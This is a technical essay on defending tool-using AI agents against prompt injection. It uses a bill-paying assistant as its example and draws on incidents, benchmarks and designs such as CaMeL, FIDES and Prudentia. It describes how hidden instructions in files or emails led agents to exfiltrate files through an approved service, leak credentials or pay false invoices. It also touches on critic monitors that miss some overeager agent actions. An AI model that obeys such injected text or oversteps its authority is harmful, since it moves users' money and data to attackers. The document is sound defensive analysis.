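In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates a program into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about how people used the programming language, so Tymshare let it write to the system directory that held the statistics file. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

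The operating system had applied its rules correctly, since the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file.

Checking file names didn't solve the problem. Banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with a good reason to write there, while protecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then let programs choose explicitly between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favor capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. Under that system, a customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to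 give.

The Friday assistant can fail in the same way, because it uses its owner's authority to do what a stranger requests in a message. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes such attacks as cases where the agent is authorized but the use is not intended.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure involving two agents. A user asks the first agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message asks for a payment. The agent forwards this request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user wanted only a summary. The second agent has a valid credential, so it makes the payment. The payment service can check who is calling, but it can't detect that a stranger's email led to the call.

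Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to an agent. The compiler's programmers knew whose authority should apply to each file, and only lacked a way to express it. An agent's developer doesn't know in advance which actions the agent will take, and the model chooses them after reading the owner's and the strangers' words together. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" and expects that developers can only make attacks on them less likely and less harmful.

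David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule would make the Friday assistant safe but unable to pay bills. The plumber has no right to move money out of the owner's account, so the assistant would lose that right as soon as it read the plumber's bill.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses Hardy's term "confused deputy" more narrowly, to mean an agent that uses its own permissions for a user who lacks them, such as an employee who asks a company's agent for everyone's salary. A developer can prevent this misuse by making the agent act with the employee's permissions. That fix wouldn't help the Friday assistant, because its owner is allowed to make the payment.

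### Files that left through an approved destination

In May 2026, Anthropic described a theft of this kind from Claude Cowork. The agent ran in a virtual machine that could access only the folder its user had selected, and an allowlist limited its network connections. The list had to include Anthropic's own service because Cowork depends on it.

An attacker could get files out of Claude's sandbox through a destination the sandbox allowed. According to Willison (2026), who wrote about the flaw in January, the security firm PromptArmor found it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions, which Claude followed. It read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service. The sandbox worked as designed. Its proxy, a program that relays the agent's network traffic and can refuse it, let the files through because Anthropic's service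 was on its list of allowed destinations.

Anthropic concluded that it had been wrong to think of each allowlist entry only as a place the agent could contact, because an entry permits everything that anyone can do there. By approving its own service so that Cowork could run, Anthropic had also approved uploads to any customer's account.

Web developers had run into the same problem ten years earlier with Content Security Policy, a defense against cross-site scripting that lets a website list the domains whose scripts may run on its pages. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) examined 26,011 distinct policies from Google's search index. Of the 15 domains that websites most often approved for scripts, 14 hosted something an attacker could use to get around the policy. Because of this and other mistakes, 94.68% of the policies that tried to limit scripts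 were ineffective. Weichselbaum and colleagues thought it infeasible to maintain a safe list for a complex website, and recommended that the site instead mark each of its own scripts with an unguessable single-use value, which an attacker's script would lack.

Anthropic's fix checks a request's credential as well as its destination. A new proxy in the virtual machine passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that session's token (a temporary credential), so it rejects requests made with an attacker's credential. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's.

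Checking the account doesn't help when a service's ordinary purpose is to send data to other people. If a misled assistant emails the owner's letters to a thief, the message comes from the owner's account with a valid token.

David C suggests a test in which we assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct use of the agent's tools. This test would have revealed the flaw in Cowork's list. The table shows the test applied to the Friday assistant.

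| Permission | Why the assistant has it | What an attacker could do with it | A possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact the model's own service | To run at all | Upload the owner's mail to another account | Accept only the session's own token |
| Read the bank password | To log in | Log in later from anywhere | Keep the password outside the compartment |
| Send mail | No reason, if it only pays bills | Forward private letters | Withhold the permission |
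| Read mail | To find the bills | Collect private letters and login codes | Allow only the folder where bills arrive |
| Make payments | To pay the bills | Pay a thief | Cap the amount |

Limiting the token, the password and outgoing mail doesn't make the assistant less useful to the owner. Limiting the assistant to one folder works only if the bills reliably arrive there, and a cap on payments will sometimes block a legitimate bill. Permission to read mail can also give access to other accounts, because many services send login codes by email.

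### A request that came from the user

In a February 2026 exercise, Claude Code gave away an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The request reached the employee in an email that looked like an ordinary message from a colleague and included a prompt ready to paste. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows that this request worked reliably but provides little evidence about how often similar ones would. The exercise also created an unexpected risk when someone shared the working prompt in the company's internal chat for discussion. A colleague pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat, so the team added a marker to the conversation that would let them notice if an agent picked it up.

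Approval prompts would have done little to prevent this theft, because the employee had already agreed to run the request. A list of approved destinations could have stopped it, because the credentials went to an outside address. Such a list didn't stop the theft from Cowork, where the attacker's account was at an approved destination. Anthropic also recommends keeping credentials where the agent can't read them.

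### Moving the credentials away

Browsers already protect credentials this way. A website can mark its login cookies so they never enter the process that runs its pages, and Chrome's password manager reveals a saved password only to a process for the right site. Reis and colleagues also say a browser should withhold saved card numbers from a page's process until the user indicates that the site should have them.

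Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions that lasts for one session, and Anthropic can cancel the token without affecting the user's login.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar change to a service that runs agents for other companies. In the original design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to look around its own container. With the tokens, the attacker could then start new sessions without restrictions. Narrowing the tokens' permissions was an obvious remedy, but it required guessing what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, and that guess becomes less safe as models improve.

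Anthropic therefore made the tokens unreachable from the environment where Claude runs code. For code repositories, the system sets up the connection when it creates the container, so Claude can fetch and submit code without handling the token. Tokens for many other services stay in a separate vault. Claude sends its request to a proxy, which uses the session's token to find the right credential and then makes the call.

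Consumer products can also keep passwords from the model, so that an injection can't make it reveal them. When Claude needs to log in to a website through the password manager 1Password, the user approves a login for that task and 1Password fills it in. Claude stops reading the page until 1Password has finished. According to Anthropic, Claude can see which login it used, but not the password, the one-time code or the rest of the user's vault. Chrome's agent can also sign in through the browser's password manager, and 9to5Google reports that the model has no direct access to stored passwords.

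### Old components held and new ones failed

Anthropic found that the established parts of its sandboxes were dependable, including gVisor (a protective layer between a container and the operating system), seccomp (a Linux filter on what a program may ask the system to do) and the software that runs its virtual machines. The part that failed in the Cowork theft was the allowlist proxy, which Anthropic had built itself.

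Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker run commands before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a malicious project could run a command as soon as a developer opened it. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading those settings.

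Researchers tricked Chrome into putting two sites in one process by exploiting mistakes in its new code. But five of the bugs reported after Site Isolation launched were timing attacks that worked across processes, so the older boundary between processes was not perfect either.

Willison (2026) praised the detail in Anthropic's account because he often finds sandbox products poorly documented. But the account covers only a few incidents at one company, and attackers may have concentrated on the newer code. The pattern is still plausible, because skilled attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp long before companies used them for agents.

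This is a problem for the repairs, because the vault and the token check are new components too. In *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, Parecki, De Ryck and Waite set out best practice for web applications that log in to other services. They strongly recommend that sensitive applications use a server that keeps the user's tokens and adds them to each request from the page. But they warn that flaws in this server can have serious consequences. For example, an attacker who got it to forward a request to the wrong address might receive the user's token. They require the server to have a list of approved destinations and suggest limiting the kinds of request it makes to each one. A developer who builds a similar proxy for an agent should probably spend more time reviewing the proxy than the virtual machine around it.

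Isolation can also make an attack harder to notice. Companies' security software couldn't see inside Cowork because the virtual machine that contained Claude also blocked that software. Administrators can export a record of events afterwards, but this doesn't let them monitor activity live. When an attack uses permitted access, the record may show only a successful, authorized request. David C still recommends detailed logs, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and the logs may show their failed attempts.

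### What the agent has to read

A misled agent can still use a credential that it cannot see. Parecki and colleagues call the equivalent problem on the web "client hijacking". Malicious code in a page can't steal a token that is on the server, but it can send requests through the page, and the server will add the token to them. This is less harmful than theft because the attacker never controls the token and has to work within the application's limits. The only way to prevent it is to stop the malicious code from running. A developer can't similarly keep malicious instructions away from an agent whose job is to read what strangers write.

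Suppose the Friday assistant's owner has $8,000 in the bank, and the bank allows payments of up to $2,000 a day. A thief with the password could empty the account in four days if nobody noticed. If the password stays outside the compartment and the assistant has access only on Fridays, a thief who sends a false invoice can take at most $2,000 that day. A limit of $300 per session reduces the possible loss to $300, but the owner has to pay larger bills by hand. The same message might work again the next Friday if it is still in the mailbox.

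Passwords are easy to hide from the model because the agent only needs them to open something. A delivery address can often be hidden too, since the browser could fill it in at the shop. But if the owner asks for a summary of a letter from their doctor, the model has to read the letter. The letter is then in the conversation, which could also contain a hidden instruction from another source to send the letter somewhere.

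The developer can still control what else is in that compartment and how data can leave it. Cowork's folder settings do part of this by letting a user choose whether Claude can only read a folder, read and change its files, or change files without deleting them. Read-only access protects the files from damage but not from theft, which the developer can prevent only by also limiting outgoing connections.

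The assistant can summarize the doctor's letter without access to strangers' mail or any outside connection except the one to the model, so the developer can remove that access without making the summary worse. But to pay the plumber, the assistant needs to read a stranger's message and send money out. It could pay a false invoice even if the password is in a vault, the token belongs to the right session and the bank is on the allowlist.

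## Letting needed data cross the boundary

The Friday assistant can pay the plumber only if the name, amount and account number cross from the mail to the bank. Developers have tried four ways to let those facts through while keeping out any instructions hidden in the email. A person can carry or approve the facts, a model can write the whole plan before the agent opens any mail, labels can follow each piece of data and limit its use, or a separate model can vet every action. The request "Find the plumber's invoice in my mail and pay it" shows how these methods differ.

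### A person carries or approves the data

When a person must approve what crosses the boundary, the assistant finds the invoice, shows the owner the amount and account number, and waits. If the owner approves, a program outside the assistant's compartment sends the money. This takes almost no computing, but the owner still has to do part of the chore, much like a Qubes user copying a file between qubes.

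File and photo pickers ask less of people. When a website wants a photo, the browser opens a window that lists the user's files. That window belongs to the browser or the operating system, so the website can't see the list or click on anything in it, and it receives only the photo the user picks. Choosing the photo also grants access to it, so the user never answers a separate permission question. Hardy's capabilities work the same way. A picker is also less tiresome than a warning, because the user wanted to choose a photo anyway.

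A spoken or typed request can do part of this. "Pay the plumber's invoice" authorizes one payment to one payee, and a program could hold the assistant to that without asking the owner anything more. But while a click identifies exactly one file, the request describes an invoice that the model still has to find by reading the mail. A thief who has sent another invoice in the plumber's name can therefore influence which payment the assistant makes.

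Zhou and Zhang distinguish documents that an agent retrieves from trusted directories. A retrieved document may supply facts, but it doesn't gain the authority to approve anything just because the agent has read it. A trusted directory may settle who the recipient is. A request therefore works like a picker when it names something that a program can look up without a model's help. If the owner has saved the plumber as a payee at the bank, the name leads to one account number that no email can change.

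If there is no saved payee, the assistant could open a picker listing the invoices it found, with each sender's address and account number, and the owner would tap one. The program that draws the list would have to keep the emails from altering it, and the owner would still need some way to recognize the right invoice.

An approval must also cover only what the owner saw, or a misled assistant could get approval for one payment and make another. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes a design called SUDP that prevents this. It ties each approval to a standard description of the operation, and a separate program that holds the credentials carries out only the operation that matches that description.

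### What the approval figures say about attention

Approval works only if people look at what they approve. Anthropic noticed within weeks that Claude Code's users paid less attention as the requests added up. This decline is better evidence of carelessness than the 93% approval rate that Anthropic found. The rate doesn't prove carelessness by itself, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and a careful reader would approve most of it too.

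Experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often while it was working. They had moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble. Anthropic doesn't consider this reliable either, because noticing an agent going off track takes technical skill and attention, and longer, more ambitious commands make it harder.

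Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. With fewer requests to review, people probably read each one more carefully, but this is a guess because Anthropic didn't publish an approval rate for the remaining requests.

Exceptions are another weak point. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, so a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can let a command run unsandboxed. The first version of Claude Cowork had no component that could grant an exception. Anthropic reasoned that a fixed boundary was better for office workers, who shouldn't have to judge a shell command that deletes files. This protects users from approving a harmful command out of fatigue, but it also prevents them from making an exception when they have a good reason to.

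The Friday assistant makes only a few payments a week, so its owner is much less likely to tire of approving them than a programmer who sees requests all day. The owner can compare the amount with the plumber's quote. The account number is harder to check, because the thief's looks just as plausible as the plumber's. The method's remaining drawback is almost entirely that the assistant does less and the person has to do more of the work.

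### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

Most agents put trusted text, such as the user's request, and untrusted text, such as a stranger's email, in one shared context. Pirch and colleagues found this in all four agents they tested. Willison regards this mixing as the root cause of prompt injection, and in 2023 he proposed dividing the work between two models, one that has tools but never receives untrusted text and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

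This is the dual-model pattern. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on it. With CaMeL, the plumber's invoice would go through these steps:

1. The privileged model reads the owner's request and the list of tools, but no mail. It writes a short program that finds the plumber's latest invoice, extracts the account number and the amount, and pays.
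2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it where the privileged model can't see it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the account number and the amount.
4. The interpreter tags both values with where they came from and who may read them.
5. Before it calls the payment tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, and either pays or refuses.

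If the email contains a hidden order to forward the owner's mail, nothing happens, because the model that reads the order can't send anything and the program has no step for forwarding. A hidden line saying that the plumber has changed banks is more dangerous. It needs no extra step, only for the quarantined model to return a different account number. Willison's pattern alone doesn't stop that, which is why CaMeL adds the tags and the policy.

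*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a policy, which forbids the agent to send money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted text. This blocks payments to a thief, but it also blocks payment of a plumber's honest invoice that arrives in the same mailbox, so the owner has to approve the payment or supply the account number from somewhere else.

CaMeLoT can refuse an unsafe plan earlier than CaMeL. CaMeL checks its policy only when the program is about to call a tool, so it may process a lot of mail before the policy blocks a payment. CaMeLoT maps every path the program could take and checks the policies against that map before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of that path and can try to repair the plan, for example by adding a request for approval. This saves model calls, but CaMeLoT can reject some safe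 plans because the map simplifies loops.

### When the next step is in the email

A fixed plan can contain branches. The privileged model can write "if the invoice is over $500, ask the owner", and the email's contents then determine which branch the program takes, but they can't add a new branch. Among the ten tasks listed earlier, the question about the plumber's high bill leads to a hardware shop that nobody could have named before opening the bill. A plan written in advance has no step for that shop, so the task fails unless the agent can start again with a new request from the owner.

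Tests of CaMeL commonly use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging, with attacks planted in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports results from running CaMeL's published code on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. Progent, which checks each tool call against rules, completed 59 tasks and let 24 attacks through. SecureClaw, which keeps the usual loop of acting and reading the result, also completed 59 and let 4 through.

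So CaMeL was the safest of the three but the least useful. The size of the gap is less certain, because the researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test and didn't report a run without protection. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defenses of this type reduce the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured CaMeL's use of tokens, the small units of text that models process and providers charge for. On the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent. A household would hardly notice the added cost on a week's bills, but a company running millions of tasks would.

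Some of the function is lost because weak planner models write programs that don't work, rather than because of the design. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models. The loss shrank as the models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones. They built the extension because CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically carry over to a group of agents. One agent may treat an email as untrusted but then include part of it in its instructions to a second agent, which mistakes the text for its user's words. The extension sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately.

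### Planning for a screen in advance

CaMeL's policies rely on tools with a clear meaning, such as a payment tool that takes a recipient and an amount. Many agents instead operate a computer through its screen, where the effect of a click depends on what is displayed. These agents normally look at the screen after every step, so the model that plans their actions also reads anything an attacker has put on the page.

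In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote the whole plan in advance, without seeing the screen. A second model looks at the screen while the plan runs. It returns the position of a button or helps answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the plan uses the answer to choose a branch. The plans have to cover many situations that may never occur, so they were long. They averaged 213 lines with about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each plan served only as a fallback.

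Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs such as web browsers and spreadsheets. They report that it keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 of the automatically scored tasks in the usual way. With plans written in advance, it completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, and 31, or 28%, when it had a single attempt. Repeated attempts are fine for changing a font but not for paying an invoice, because a failed attempt may already have sent the money.

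The planner's quality mattered more than the quality of the model watching the screen. On one set of 60 tasks, three very different screen models each completed 65% to 68% within five attempts. Better planners should therefore recover more of the lost tasks without a change to the boundary.

An attacker can't add steps to these plans but can imitate a page element that an existing step acts on. Many plans begin by dismissing a cookie banner, so Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement that looked like one. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking other models to check, but neither reliably stopped the attacks.

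Token use depended heavily on how often the planner ran. The version based on CaMeL plans once and used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES, a Microsoft design that calls the planner again at every step with the full history, used 29.6 times as many. The two completed similar numbers of tasks within five attempts.

### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that calls its planner repeatedly so that the agent can learn as it works. FIDES attaches labels to everything the agent handles. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people on both lists may read it.

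These rules quickly restrict an ordinary agent, because everything goes into one conversation. Suppose the Friday assistant reads an email from the plumber, which the owner and the plumber may read, and then one from the owner's sister, which the owner and the sister may read. The conversation is now untrusted, and only the owner may read anything derived from it. The assistant can't make a payment, because payments require a trusted conversation. It can't answer the plumber or the sister, because neither may read the other's email. Nothing in the loop removes a label, so the assistant can do less and less as it opens more messages.

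FIDES slows this down by hiding untrusted data from the planner. The email goes into a variable, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the email. A quarantined model can answer questions about the contents, and the developer can restrict the form of the answer. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer about an untrusted email, because one bit is unlikely to carry an attack. The planner can also read the email itself, but the conversation then takes on the email's labels.

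For the invoice, the planner would check whether there is a bill from the plumber, get a yes, and pass the hidden account number and amount to the payment tool. Whether the money goes out depends on the policy. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the payment rule checked only that the agent had made the decision to pay in a trusted conversation, not where the account number came from, so the thief's invoice would pass. A stricter rule that also checks the account number's source would block both the thief's invoice and the plumber's, as in CaMeLoT's example.

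FIDES stopped the attacks in the benchmark. With GPT-4o, 152 injections worked against an unprotected agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off. With the policies on, the benchmark's scoring counted three successful injections, but the researchers examined them by hand and concluded that they weren't real injections.

The next table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them. The agents ran on o1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have surpassed. The second column gives the share of tasks in which the agent can't choose its next step until it has read some data.

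| Part of AgentDojo | Next step depends on data | No protection | Labels on an ordinary agent | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Messaging | 42.9% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |

Across all 97 tasks, this is a drop from about 81% without protection to about 62% with FIDES. The loss is roughly in line with the share of tasks that depend on what the agent reads, shown in the second column. FIDES lost 5.5 percentage points in office work, where few tasks do, and 40 points in banking, where nearly half do. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and a rule that blocks instructions from untrusted files also blocks the helpful ones. Costa and colleagues count most of these failures as intended.

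Part of the loss will probably disappear as models improve. With the policies switched off, FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, because the model often misused the variables. With o1, the difference was only 6.3 points. But even better models can't complete the tasks that the policies block on purpose. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the extra questions to the quarantined model add delay and tokens, but they didn't publish token counts for FIDES on AgentDojo.

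### Counting approvals instead of failures

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, think comparisons like this one are unfair to labels because the protected agent has to finish alone, while the unprotected one would in practice need a person to approve every important action. They instead count how many tasks each agent finishes without human approval.

| Agent, using OpenAI's o3-mini | AgentDojo tasks completed with no approvals |
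|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every important action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia is the successor to FIDES. Its planner has access to the policies, so it can look for a plan that complies with them and avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. With o4-mini, a newer model, Prudentia needed 19.2 human approvals across the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed about as many tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). By this measure, labels restore some functionality for the user, because people have to approve only the actions that the policy can't decide.

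An agent using labels can still complete tasks that don't depend on untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues also ran Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent comments on or upvotes a post on a page that contains text from attackers. Prudentia stopped every attack, needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as an ordinary agent.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data as trustworthy. If a colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each job. Endorsing an invoice is riskier. In the Friday example, the thief's line is written in invisible characters, so the owner would be vouching for text they can't see. If the owner approves the payment instead, they at least see the amount and the destination. The design of these prompts matters a lot, but Kolluri and colleagues leave it to future work.

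### A separate model vets each action

Chrome's agent reads web pages and decides what to do as it goes, so it can follow a bill to a hardware shop that nobody had named. Parker explains that a safeguard called the User Alignment Critic checks each action after the planner has chosen it. The critic receives a description of the action but not the page's unfiltered content, so a malicious page can't instruct it directly. If it judges that the action doesn't serve the user's goal, it blocks the action and sends the planner the reason. After repeated failures, the planner can hand the task back to the user.

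The critic is good at catching an agent that has gone after a different goal. If a hidden line told the assistant to forward the owner's tax documents, the proposed email would have nothing to do with paying a plumber. The false invoice is much harder to catch because the owner asked for a payment to the plumber, and the proposed payment appears to be that one. Hiding the invoice email protects the critic from the thief, but it also hides clues such as a strange sender address.

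In addition to the critic's check, Chrome's agent is supposed to stop and ask the user before making a payment, so the user again has to look at an account number.

A critic that is a model will also make mistakes. Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behavior before it happens, so roughly one case in six gets through. That is useful as one layer, but unlike CaMeL, it doesn't guarantee which steps an agent can take. Mistakes in the other direction would block some legitimate actions.

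Of the four methods, vetting probably preserves the most function. Its main drawbacks are the compute needed to run another model for every action and some remaining risk. Parker published no figures on completed tasks, successful attacks or added tokens, so nobody outside Google can yet compare the critic with CaMeL and FIDES.

### Getting the account number from somewhere else

The false invoice is difficult for all these methods because the account number comes from an email the thief controls. If the policy lets the agent use that number, the money goes to the thief, but blocking the number prevents any payment. The developer can avoid this choice by getting the number from another source.

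If the bank has the plumber saved as a payee, a plan written in advance can look up the account there and take only the amount from the invoice. The thief can then change how much the plumber gets, up to the owner's spending limit, but can't redirect the money. CaMeLoT's sample rule doesn't allow an amount from untrusted text, so the policy would need an exception, which the spending limit makes reasonable.

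The owner then needs to check only new payees. An owner who pays four bills a week makes about 200 payments a year. If ten of them go to someone new, the assistant makes the other 190 without asking, and the owner has ten account numbers to check instead of 200. That is few enough to check each one by calling the business on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

Some payments will still be delayed. A plumber who really changes banks will send an email that looks much like the thief's, so the assistant will have to hold that bill until the owner has called.

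## Measuring overhead, lost tasks and whether people keep isolation on

The phone call to the plumber takes the owner a few minutes but uses no computer time. A test that measured only processor time, or only whether the assistant eventually paid the bill, would miss those minutes. A developer assessing the effects of isolation has to measure compute, lost tasks and the user's extra work separately.

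### Running each task with and without isolation

The developer gives the same agent the same tasks twice, once with isolation and once without, and keeps the model, the instructions and the tools unchanged. Agents don't behave the same way every time, so each task needs several runs under both conditions. For each run, the developer records:

- the time, peak memory and tokens the agent used;
- whether it finished the task, judged by the result;
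- how many things a person had to do, such as approving a request, copying a file or logging in again.

Time comparisons should cover only the tasks that the agent finished both with and without isolation. A blocked task often ends early, which can make isolation look fast. Suppose ten tasks take a minute each without isolation. With isolation, nine take 63 seconds and the tenth stops with an error after ten seconds. The total falls from 600 seconds to 577, so isolation seems to save 4% of the time, even though it slowed nine tasks by 5% and made the tenth fail.

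*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) gives a simple scale for the user's extra work. A step is "native" if it takes no more actions than on an ordinary computer, "frictionless" if it takes one or two more, and "with friction" if it takes three or more. Copying a file between qubes would be in the last group.

A developer might want to combine these measurements into one score. Suppose they test three designs for the Friday assistant on ten tasks, including paying the bills. Each task takes a minute without isolation. The score is the average of the percentage of tasks finished and the assistant's speed as a percentage of its speed without isolation.

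| Design | Tasks finished | Added time per finished task | Extra actions by the owner | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Slow compartments, with a safe route for account numbers | 10 of 10 | 25% | 0 | 90 |
| B. Mail and bank completely separate | 9 of 10 | 2% | 0 | 94 |
| C. Owner approves every crossing | 10 of 10 | 2% | 12 | 99 |

Design B scores higher than design A because losing one task in ten takes five points off the score, while a 25% delay takes off ten. But design A makes the owner wait only an extra two and a half minutes in total, while design B leaves them to pay the bills by hand, which might take half an hour. Design C wins only because the score doesn't count the owner's twelve approvals. Different weights would change the order, but the score still wouldn't show that a faster computer would reduce design A's delay without recovering design B's lost task.

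### Three sets of compute figures

Some ways of isolating an agent now take very little computing. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that restricts a single Linux command using rules built into the operating system. On a six-core machine with 8 GB of memory, the tool added about 5 milliseconds to the median time, over 20 runs, of a command that only prints some text. Docker, a widely used container system, took roughly a quarter of a second in total, about 44 times as long as Sandlock.

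That difference matters if the agent starts a new compartment for every command. Wang and Zheng say an agent task may run dozens of commands a minute. At 30 a minute, Sandlock would add 0.15 seconds to each minute and Docker nearly eight. A developer who keeps one container open for the whole task would wait the quarter of a second only once. Chrome's figures also depended on reuse, which is why its overhead was much higher for a single page with many small parts than for ordinary browsing.

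Sandlock is fast, but it isolates a command less strongly than a virtual machine does, because the restricted command still uses the computer's own operating system. Wang and Zheng don't claim that Sandlock protects against flaws in that system, and they recommend a small virtual machine for a service that runs code from mutually hostile customers. They also tested a few common programming tools, which worked once they could use their temporary folders. That is encouraging, but the test is much too small to show how many tasks Sandlock would block.

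In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how long it takes to save and restore an agent's compartment. An agent that tries several fixes for a bug has to return to an earlier state whenever one fails, which means restoring both the files and the memory of running programs. E2B, an existing sandbox system built on virtual machines, took about 1.07 seconds to save a state and 0.42 seconds to restore one.

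DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed. In the recorded runs, an average step changed about 12% of the programs' memory and 0.005% of the files. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer and puts an empty one on top for new changes, so going back only requires switching layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the program and can quickly start another from it. Saving took 10.83 milliseconds, but the agent didn't have to wait because DeltaBox saved while the model was working out its next step. Restoring took 1.86 milliseconds on average.

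Dong and colleagues replayed 12 recorded attempts to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in Python projects. They used a virtual machine with 8 GB of memory on a 96-core server. DeltaBox added 1–2% to the total time, while E2B added 64–86%. These figures don't include the time taken to start the virtual machine. Because the test repeated actions that had already worked, it couldn't show whether the sandbox made any tasks impossible.

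Restoring an earlier state can benefit users, since an agent can safely try a risky command if the developer can undo it. But this only reverses changes inside the compartment, so it can't reverse a payment that has left the bank.

*IsolateGPT* (2024) describes an assistant that runs each app in its own compartment with its own model instance, while a trusted hub passes messages between them. The researchers compared it with an otherwise similar assistant without isolation on 103 queries, using GPT-4, and found that the overhead came mostly from the model.

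| Type of query | Queries | Without isolation | With isolation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | +10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | +22% |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | +116% |
| Several apps that work together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | +99% |

The paper's main result is that isolation added at most about 30% to the time for just over three-quarters of the queries. This is accurate, but 62 of the 103 queries needed one app or none. An assistant that mostly works across several services would take about twice as long with isolation. Nearly all the extra time on multi-service queries went into models choosing apps and looking up stored data. In a sample of a tenth of the queries, isolation also made the model bill 1.85 times as high. Some of this overhead was avoidable, because the test restarted every compartment for each query.

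### Tasks chosen to fit the sandbox

*IsolateGPT* also reports that isolation caused no loss of function. The versions with and without isolation both answered every query that used a single app or several independent ones, and both got 95% right when the apps had to work together. But the design can ask for the user's consent three times in one exchange between two apps. A person would have to read those requests, while the test software granted them all automatically.

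In one of the paper's case studies, a user mentions a recent heart operation while booking a doctor's appointment, then later asks for a flight to Paris. Without isolation, the assistant books the flight and passes the medical details to the travel app, which had vaguely asked for personal information. With isolation, the user refuses to share the stored data, so the travel app reports that information is missing and the user has to type it in. The researchers consider this extra effort necessary, and it is worthwhile for the user, but the 103 queries did not measure it.

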